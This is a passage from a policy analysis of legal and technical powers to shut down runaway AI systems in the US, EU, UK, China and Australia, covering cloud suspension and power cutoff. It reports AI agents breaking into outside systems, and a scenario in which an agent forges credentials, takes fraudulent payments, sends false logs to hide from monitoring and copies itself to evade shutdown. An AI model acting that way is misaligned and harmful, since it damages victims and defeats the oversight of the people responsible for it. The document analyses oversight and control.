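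Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the override as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Complying with 50 different audit systems would be wasteful, but the three main state laws are so similar that the current cost is probably modest. States can also react faster. California ordered a review of its incident definition within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, and the override could prevent the state from acting on the results.

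The override's three subjects do not include emergency shutdowns, so read literally it would let states ban a dangerous model but not require a report about it. A court might still infer that Congress meant to reserve shutdowns for the federal government. No state now has the power to order one, so the immediate effect would be the loss of the information that state-required reports provide.

Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she published an outline that would override only state laws that give less protection than the federal law, but Broadband Breakfast reports that there was still no bill text a week later. Lieu also rejects a federal ceiling on state protections and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. It isn't clear that Obernolte would support a federal minimum that states could exceed, since a single national standard was one of his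 main arguments for the bill.

### The lame-duck session and the new Congress

Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. It has a Republican co-author and avoids the main dispute over state law, which makes it easier to pass on its own. But supporters of overriding state law might refuse to let it pass separately, because they would lose a bargaining chip.

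The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee also has a claim to jurisdiction over it. Moran's narrower AI Incident Reporting Act has been before the Energy and Commerce Committee since 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. The negotiations with Thune and Klobuchar were continuing in November, according to Kyler's opinion piece *Legislation to control AI is promising*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the superintelligence ban have not become law either.

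Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may use the session to restrict exports of AI chips, which would leave less time for shutdown powers. Any bill that has not passed by January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, will have to be reintroduced. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair on 18 November, so he will help set the majority's agenda. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, so members will have a reason to act.

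The new majority can bring a stronger bill to a vote, but President Trump can still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until Congress has put a list of federal safeguards in place.

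## What can the European Union and other governments order?

The European Union already has much of the power that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. By early December, it had announced only requests for information. Britain, China and Australia have older laws that officials could try to use against a runaway model, but none was written for that purpose.

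General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US laws. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission lists loss of control among these risks, alongside cyberattacks and biological or nuclear incidents, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Commission can therefore act on a model's own behaviour, without looking for a foreign user as US officials did in June.

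### From a question to a withdrawal

Article 91 of the Act (consolidated text) lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to check whether a developer is complying, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can then test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this only if the developer's answers were insufficient to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow the office to ask for the weights, the source code and every kind of access that the developer's employees have. The office can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do, which makes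 it harder for the company to prepare the model for a particular test.

A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation. Under Article 90, if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons. The alert doesn't oblige the office to act, and the office can investigate without one. Alerts probably matter mainly because it would be awkward for a public body to ignore a written warning from so many experts.

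Article 93 gives the Commission the power to stop a model. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the only stated condition for this stronger step is that it be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission demand a withdrawal without the evaluation it needs to demand better safeguards. A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why safeguards weren't enough.

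Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses. The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. If a stop would cost that company €50 million a day, it would lose more by obeying for a week than by paying the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them. The daily fines in the two House bills would put more pressure on a company that refused to obey.

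### What can the developer say in its defence?

The Commission normally has to hear the developer before it restricts a model. Article 94 of the Act applies a rule from EU product law that gives companies at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the Commission may act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

The developer can argue that the incident happened in a test the Act doesn't cover, that the risk doesn't extend across the EU, or that a milder measure would work. It can also offer to fix the problem, and if it does so during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This is a sensible outcome for both sides if somebody checks the fix.

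A fine requires more procedure than a restriction. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and let it see the documents behind the findings. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers. Anthropic received no comparable findings, time to reply or access to documents in June.

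A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. It normally has two months to ask them to annul a restriction. The restriction stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

### A case in two countries

In a hypothetical case, a US developer hosts an AI agent on servers in Virginia and sells it to European companies. A Dutch freight firm uses the agent to follow up on late deliveries. The agent finds a password, breaks into the booking systems of a warehouse in Poland and a medical supplier in Portugal, and deletes other firms' orders to move the freight firm's orders up the queue. Hospitals run short of supplies, and the losses reach €40 million.

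The first problem is which authority should act. National authorities usually supervise AI systems, meaning finished products, while the AI Office supervises the underlying models. But since an amendment in July 2026, Article 75 has given the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model. The US developer made both the agent and the model, so the Polish authority could not itself ban the agent. It could send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

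The office doesn't have to wait for Poland. The rough estimates below assume that it starts at once and the developer cooperates.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Minimum time in law | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A need to check compliance | None | 2 weeks |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | None | 4 weeks |
| Hearing | A proposed restriction and its grounds | 10 working days, unless urgent | 2 weeks |
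| Decision to restrict | A restriction that is necessary and appropriate | None | 2 weeks |

The total is ten weeks, or six if the Commission skips the evaluation. Both figures are optimistic for a new office with little practice, and even six weeks is far longer than the 18 days that the US order against Anthropic lasted. A fine would take longer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

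If the Dutch firm built the agent itself and only rented the model, national authorities would instead be responsible for the agent under Article 79. An authority first has to evaluate the agent and find that it breaks the Act. The authority then gives the company up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw the agent. If the company does neither, the authority can provisionally ban the agent in its own country. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object, and the ban counts as justified if none does.

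This procedure would be far too slow for an agent with stolen passwords, though it suits a faulty product that sells slowly. If the evaluation took four weeks, Poland could ban the agent after about seven weeks. Portugal might have to wait for the three months to pass or run its own evaluation, so a ban in both countries could take nearly five months. If anyone objected, the Commission would have six months from Poland's notification of the ban to decide whether it was justified, so the whole process could take nearly eight months.

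Even a quick restriction would control who can buy the model in the EU but not where the model's agents can operate. If an American firm used the same agent, the agent could still break into the warehouse in Poland. To prevent that, the Commission would need the developer to fix or stop the model in Virginia.

### Could the Commission act within days?

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has violated the Act, meaning that the evidence so far points to a violation. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

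In the case above, this could shorten ten weeks to a few days. But the Commission would have to identify a violation, and an escape alone isn't one, because the developer might have assessed the risk, taken reasonable precautions and been unlucky. The Commission would therefore find it hardest to act quickly against a dangerous model from a careful company. The slower route under Article 93 doesn't expressly require a violation.

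A developer could also question whether the Commission had the authority to write this rule. The Act lets it adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for evaluations and fines, and an emergency ban is neither. When EU lawmakers wanted to give the Commission interim powers over online platforms, they put them in the Digital Services Act itself.

The Commission's best precedent for interim orders is *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could take interim measures even though the regulation didn't mention them, because its final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. The same argument works fairly well for AI, since the Act gives the Commission power to withdraw a model in the end. But the first developer to receive an interim order will probably challenge that reasoning in court. Lawmakers could remove the doubt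 by adding the interim power to the Act and giving it a time limit, since Article 5(3) doesn't have one.

### Does the Act reach a model used only inside the company?

The main model in the July attack was internal, but the Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market and excludes research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

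The Commission disagrees, though its statements don't quite match. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. An unnamed official told Euronews, more narrowly, that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier took the same position in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report published by The New Indian Express.

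The virus comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The exclusion depends on whether the company has released the model, and an escape doesn't count as a release. The Act covers "testing in real world conditions", but that term means a planned trial of a product for its intended purpose. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also say that the current rules don't apply to the testing phase. Benifei has good reason to defend his own law, so his admission is some evidence for this reading.

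The Commission has a better argument that the Act covers models a company uses in its daily work. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the Act can cover other internal use. For example, an unreleased model that screens every request to a public chatbot is arguably essential to a service. The recital also exempts models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, as *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) notes, and OpenAI would rely on that exemption for July.

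Even if the Act applies, Article 93 is poorly suited to internal models, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling are ways to take a product off the market, and internal models aren't on the market. The Commission would have to rely on its power to require risk-reducing measures, which it can use only after an evaluation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should say what these measures can include, and suggested cutting off internet access until a developer solves the safety problem. After an escape, this would help much more than removing a chatbot from European phones.

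The Commission could also put pressure on a developer through its public models in Europe, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It would not have this leverage over a company that releases nothing there.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*.

### What the Commission has done since August

On 31 July, before the Commission's new powers began, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, and that the Commission was considering a more formal follow-up (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

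The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers how they protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor use after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most recipients were therefore asked about copyright, though the safety questions may have been more demanding.

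The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from mandatory ones, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request, so a developer would be unwise to treat these as optional.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced that the AI Office had sent developers requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the July attack and to Anthropic's three breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. The August requests covered the same three subjects, so Virkkunen may have been referring to those rather than to a second round.

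No restriction, withdrawal or fine against a model developer was publicly known by 2 December, when Mätzler's article on the first requests appeared. The Scientific Panel met Virkkunen in October and warned of weak safety practices at leading laboratories, but there is no public sign that it has sent a qualified alert.

This slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Dialogue can work well if a company reports all its own problems, but Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident to it.

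The office may also be too small. It has around 125 staff to oversee all the general-purpose models on the EU market, and both Benifei and Pandit want it to have more staff. Politics is another constraint, since most of the developers are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

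The United States can block the Commission's access to evidence. After the June export order, which was about misuse, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. Article 92 entitles the Commission to examine a model, but an American developer is unlikely to break US export law to allow this.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and can't order them to withdraw a model. After a serious incident, ministers would have to use general emergency law.

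The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare can include deaths or disrupted supplies of food, energy, money or health care. The need must be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it. The regulations can forbid specified activities, which could include running a particular model. They lapse within a week unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and expire after 30 days even if approved.

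An agent that shut down hospital computers across a region would probably qualify. The attack on Hugging Face would not have, even if the company had been British, because stolen credentials don't seriously damage human welfare. The government didn't use the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it probably wouldn't use it for a smaller event.

Unlike EU law, the Act doesn't depend on whether a company has released its model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and emergency regulations could stop an internal model there. They would do little about a model on American servers, though they could perhaps make British companies block access to it.

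An incident at a British AI laboratory would give ministers no power under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset. The Act names AI as a sensitive sector and allows ministers to block or undo a deal, or freeze it while they investigate. They could use it, for example, to stop a hostile investor from buying the laboratory.

### China

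China regulates AI services mainly before and during their release to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model (for instance through further training) and report to the regulator.

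These measures let the authorities stop a deployed service. Where no other law sets the penalty, they can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it by technical means. The measures don't specify what a provider must show to have a suspension lifted.

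The authorities wrote these rules with forbidden content in mind, so they would fit a chatbot that insults the government better than an agent that breaks into a warehouse's computers. Officials would more naturally use the Cybersecurity Law against the agent. That law requires companies that run networks to prepare emergency plans, respond to security incidents and report them. In a major emergency, it also allows restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Such restrictions could isolate a runaway agent, but they would also isolate everyone else in the area.

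Like the EU Act, the 2023 measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The Cybersecurity Law could still apply if such a model attacked a network, because its duties apply to network operators whether or not they sell an AI service.

### Australia

Australia has no AI law that lets officials withdraw a model. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws. The strongest of these for dealing with a runaway AI agent is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers assets such as power grids, hospitals and data centres.

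If an incident seriously threatens such an asset and the country's stability, defence or security, a minister can authorise officials to intervene for up to 20 days. They can demand information or direct a company to act, and as a last resort the government's own cyber specialists can intervene directly. The directions go to whoever runs the threatened asset, so officials could make a hospital disconnect its computers, but the Act gives them no clear power over a developer in San Francisco whose agents are attacking the hospital.

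The Australian government learned of OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal three months late, so no minister could have used any emergency power before then. A parliamentary inquiry can question witnesses and recommend new laws, but it can't order a company to switch off a model. Its most useful recommendation would be to require developers, wherever they are based, to tell a system's owner within days if their agents enter it. Australia would struggle to enforce this against a company with no local business, but OpenAI and its main competitors all have Australian customers they could lose.

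## Can the authorities cut off the computing power of a running system?

If a developer can't or won't stop a system, officials have to turn to whoever runs the machines. A cloud company can suspend an account within minutes, often without a court order. Cutting the electricity is slower, harms more bystanders and may not stop the system. Officials didn't need to take either step after the June order against Anthropic, which concerned misuse, because the company switched off its own models within hours.

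*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut off an AI system's electricity quickly. It considers only US authorities, and only the sites where finished models run.

### When would cutting the power make sense?

Many agents use a model over the internet through an account with its developer, so the developer can stop them by closing the account. An agent that has its own copy of a model is harder to stop, and Colgan and colleagues build their main scenario around such an agent.

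In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a private copy of a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space and power. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

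Colgan and colleagues call this a middle-range scenario. The hardware is in an identifiable place, the developer can't shut down the software, and the danger is moderate enough that officials still have to follow the law. If civilisation were threatened, officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside.

Disconnecting the data centre from the power grid is the last of the paper's six steps because it is the costliest and least precise. The earlier steps are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, and forcing network companies to cut the connection. Officials would need the last step only if both the firm and the data centre's operator failed to act. The paper argues that a capable system could cause this failure by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

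But an agent that could manage all that would be more than moderately capable, and it would probably have copied itself elsewhere by then. The paper excludes agents that can quickly re-establish themselves on other machines, so its scenario covers a narrow range of cases. That scenario is most plausible if the people in charge don't believe the officials. The firm's logs look clean, and the data centre's operator has a paying tenant who might sue.

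### From an intrusion to a machine

The table follows the chain that starts with an attack and ends at the electricity supply. The times are rough estimates that assume officials have already completed any necessary earlier steps.

| Step | Who controls it | Legal order if they refuse | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the system | Victims, and the company whose network the attack comes from | Subpoena or court order for account records | Hours to months |
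| Find the machines | Cloud provider, or data centre operator and tenant | The same, or a search warrant | Hours to days |
| Suspend the account | Cloud provider | Temporary restraining order | Minutes with consent, days without |
| End the processes | Whoever operates the machines | Restraining order or search warrant | Hours to weeks |
| Cut the network | Data centre operator, or many internet carriers | An order against each | Hours at one site, otherwise weeks |
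| Cut the electricity | Utility, plus the operator for backup power | Court orders against both | Days to weeks |

Victims usually see only the internet address that an attack comes from. If the address belongs to a cloud company, the company can look up the account behind it, but that account may not be the attacker's. In July, OpenAI's agents worked partly through another customer's application at Modal, so a lookup would have identified that customer first. In the RubyGems case, four months passed before outside researchers publicly linked the packages to OpenAI.

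Federal law lets a cloud company give officials account records without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (18 U.S.C. § 2702). This exception would probably cover an agent loose in a hospital's systems. For an agent that only collects false consulting fees, officials would need a subpoena or a court order.

A cloud provider can usually tell which machine is running a customer's software. A colocation operator knows which racks a tenant rents, but may not know what runs on them. It would have to ask the tenant, whose own records could be wrong, as OpenAI's were in July.

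### What cloud companies can already do

Cloud contracts give providers broad rights to suspend customers. Amazon Web Services can suspend a customer immediately on notice under its standard agreement if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Google Cloud's standard terms usually give customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules, but allow immediate suspension in some cases, for instance to protect Google's infrastructure. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which may give them more protection from suspension.

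Amazon used this kind of right in January 2021, when it suspended the social network Parler over violent posts, about a day after giving notice. Parler sued, and within two weeks a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. But Parler was back online with another host in February, so losing one provider only interrupted its service.

Providers may also hesitate because they would lose revenue, a customer could sue them if the officials turned out to be wrong, and some own a stake in the developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Congress could protect a provider from liability if it suspends an account in good faith at the government's written request. The protection should expire after a few days unless a judge approves the suspension, so that officials can't use such requests to avoid the courts.

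A colocation operator may have weaker rights because it mainly rents out space and power. In the Brown scenario, its contract might not let it act on what a tenant's software does to strangers.

### Why the courts are the realistic route

Colgan and colleagues think officials will have to go to court if private firms don't act voluntarily. No official has a clear power to order a fast disconnection, but a judge can order an unwilling operator to shut down its facility. The order could also cover the backup generators, which the electricity company doesn't control.

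Courts already allow something similar against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In April 2011 the US Justice Department sued 13 unnamed people behind the Coreflood botnet for fraud and illegal interception. Within days, a judge let the government replace its control servers and send the infected machines a command to stop.

Microsoft's action against the Rustock botnet a month earlier took longer. Microsoft filed a sealed complaint and, about five weeks later, seized servers from five hosting companies in seven cities with a court order and the help of US marshals. Some of that time probably went into making sure that all the servers went offline together.

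These cases suggest that a prepared legal team could get an order against an AI system within days. The false consulting fees in the Brown scenario would help, because the Attorney General can ask for an injunction against fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1345), a claim that wasn't available in the July attack. But fraud requires a person who intends to deceive, and the firm in the scenario doesn't know what its agent is doing. Suing unnamed defendants might get a case through its first days, while nobody knows who is responsible, but probably not much further.

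A search warrant could be faster still. A federal judge can issue one by telephone if officials show probable cause that machines contain evidence of a crime or that someone used them to commit it. Investigators don't have to identify a culprit, which is useful when the cause may be software rather than a person. But warrants are meant for securing evidence, and a court might object if officials used one mainly to shut a system down.

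Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers even the question of who should decide unsettled. The criticism mostly applies to the Kill Switch Act, which requires only large developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism. In the Brown scenario the developer has no control over the agent, and a mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold.

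### Do cloud companies know their customers?

Officials could act faster if every cloud account had a verified owner. The US has been considering such a requirement since 19 January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The department published a proposal in January 2024.

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule would require cloud providers to run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers, and their foreign resellers would face similar duties. Providers would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of certain AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on accounts from certain foreign jurisdictions. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* quotes the department's view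 that many providers already collect the necessary information, which suggests that the extra cost would be modest. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

The proposal would do little about a runaway agent. Its reporting duty covers training, but the agent runs a model that is already trained, and its identity checks are meant for foreign customers. The agent in the Brown scenario uses the verified account of what seems to be an American firm, so it would pass any check. The rule would work better against an agent that opens a new account with another provider, if that provider required proof of a human owner. It would also help if every large customer had a contact who can answer at any hour and has the authority to stop the customer's systems.

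Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers of advanced chips to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are linked to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A licence is needed if the data centre gives such customers access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of chip power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need to know about their customers' customers.

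The threshold is too high to cover a single escaped copy. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold of 12 million units equals roughly 760 of them, far more than one copy needs. Whether the rule applies also depends on who the customers are, not on how an agent behaves.

### Ending the processes

Suspending an account doesn't necessarily stop everything an agent has started. Cloud software often restarts failed programs automatically, and an agent may have scheduled tasks or passed work to other agents. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends that network operators rehearse a shutdown by withdrawing an agent's permission halfway through a set of harmless tasks, then checking independently whether its queued actions stopped, its delegated tasks ended and its credentials no longer worked.

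A court order should cover the same things. If it names only "the agent", a provider could comply by closing one program and leaving a scheduled copy to start later. The order should also require the provider to save the logs and a copy of the system before shutting it down.

If nobody can end the processes, the next option is to cut the system's internet connection. Colgan and colleagues warn that this would involve many private companies, and that a single missed route would keep the system connected. They consider the available legal powers unsuitable, untested or both. For example, the Communications Act lets the president close wire communications facilities, but only during a war or a threat of war (47 U.S.C. § 606).

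Cutting off a system is much easier from inside the data centre. A colocation operator can unplug the network cables to one tenant's racks or switch off their power circuits. Switching off the circuits also cuts the racks' backup power and leaves other tenants online. Officials who know the address should therefore send someone there before they call the electricity company.

### Cutting the electricity

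US electricity law has no procedure for disconnecting a data centre because an AI agent is out of control. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules weren't written for a sudden need to disconnect an industrial site, or for software in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. State rules generally let a utility disconnect a customer for dangerous wiring or, after notice, for unpaid bills, but a data centre with a runaway agent might not meet either condition.

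Federal emergency powers mainly exist to keep electricity flowing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order companies to generate and deliver power during a shortage. Section 215A lets it order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president identifies a threat to the grid. An AI agent that was attacking power companies might count as such a threat, but the section covers electronic attacks only if they are a "malicious act", and lawyers could argue over whether software can commit one.

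A 2025 Texas law requires very large new users of electricity to install equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid runs short. The equipment would work just as well for cutting power to a runaway AI system, but the law doesn't provide for that use.

Federal regulators are also testing interruptible supply. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked grid operators for new services for large users willing to limit their consumption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Equinix's Cy McGeady, Who Called Power AI's Binding Constraint, Joins Ratepayer Fights* (2026). A contract for such a service could list an AI emergency as a ground for disconnection, which would avoid most of the legal uncertainty. WilmerHale's *Data Centers And The 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes the POWER Up Act, a bill that would give federal regulators more authority over how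 large data centres connect to the grid. Congress could also use the bill to require a disconnection plan.

Even a lawful order might leave the machines running. Colgan and colleagues list five ways an order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's hardware, legal and institutional uncertainty, and backup power. They cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The government itself relies on this ability. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators during a heatwave in July 2026.

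Many data centres store enough diesel to run for a day or more. If a site has fuel for 48 hours, an agent there can keep working that long after the utility disconnects the site, or longer if a tanker arrives. Some AI sites also produce much of their own electricity. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of the Colossus data centre. To cut the power there, officials would have to reach the utility and either the turbines' operator or the gas supplier.

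Sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. On 10 July 2024 a fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power within minutes. The grid suddenly lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to keep the voltage from rising too far. A planned disconnection could be more gradual, but that would give the agent more time.

### Who else would lose service?

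Cloud companies divide powerful machines among many customers, so a hospital's patient records may be on the same hardware as the agent. Suspending the agent's account leaves those records available, but cutting power to the building makes them unavailable unless backup generators start. The generators would also keep the agent running.

Cutting off computing power can disrupt services that many people rely on. In April 2009, the FBI raided a Dallas data centre and seized equipment. The owner's chief executive said that nearly 50 businesses lost access to their email and data, and that the raid affected some people's access to 911, the emergency number. A larger failure, the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, disrupted Gmail, YouTube and OpenAI's service for software developers for nearly three hours, according to LawNext's *AI Blackouts Are Coming*.

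Broadband Breakfast asks whether shared sites that serve banks and networks could accept interruptible power, as AI training campuses might. They probably couldn't without a tested backup for each essential tenant. A campus with one tenant is much easier to disconnect, but the agent in the Brown scenario runs in a shared building.

Cutting grid power to a shared site is a poor option under the earlier cost-benefit rule, because it costs a lot and may avert little harm. Unplugging one tenant's racks could avert more harm at a small fraction of the cost. Grid disconnection is therefore hard to justify unless the operator has refused entry or nobody can tell which racks the agent is using.

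### Copies, stolen weights and hardware abroad

An agent with access to its own weights could move to other computers before any court acts. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. But the agent would also need suitable chips there, and most of the hospitals and utilities it had broken into wouldn't have them. The lack of chips is the best reason to think the Brown scenario could last long enough for a court order to be useful. This reason is weaker for smaller models, which can run on more ordinary hardware.

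An agent with copies at several cloud providers is much harder to stop than an agent with only one copy. If five providers each have an independent 90% chance of stopping their copy in time, all five succeed only 59% of the time, and a single surviving copy can start new ones. Officials would have to coordinate the shutdowns, as Microsoft did with Rustock, because an agent that loses one copy may use the others to open new accounts.

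If thieves have stolen the weights, they can run the model on their own chips, so there is no cloud account to suspend. Anything the thieves do with the model is misuse, and the police can look for them and their hardware as in any other criminal case. If the model later escapes the thieves' control, officials must deal with a loss-of-control incident without help from a developer or cloud provider.

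For hardware abroad, the owner's nationality can matter as much as the hardware's location. A US court can order an American cloud company to suspend an account on its servers in Ireland because the court has jurisdiction over the company. If a foreign company owns the servers, US officials have to ask its government for help, and formal requests can take months. A phone call to the provider may work sooner if it is willing to cooperate.

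Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's unenforced export control on the weights of advanced models. An American developer that puts a copy of its model on foreign-owned servers may therefore need no licence for the weights, even though US officials could not switch that copy off directly.

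## Could training compute be capped after an incident?

Shutting down an AI system stops its running copies, but its developer can still train a successor with the same fault. A cap on training compute would limit the computing power used to train any new model. No US or EU law sets such a cap today. The June order against Anthropic, which concerned misuse, restricted access to two finished models but did not stop the company from training more.

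A cap could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI had already trained the models involved. A cap makes more sense when models from several developers fail in the same way and nobody can explain why, since researchers then need time before anyone builds more capable models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend the development of one company's model. Capping the whole industry would take a broader law, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development.

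### How much compute does a model take?

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

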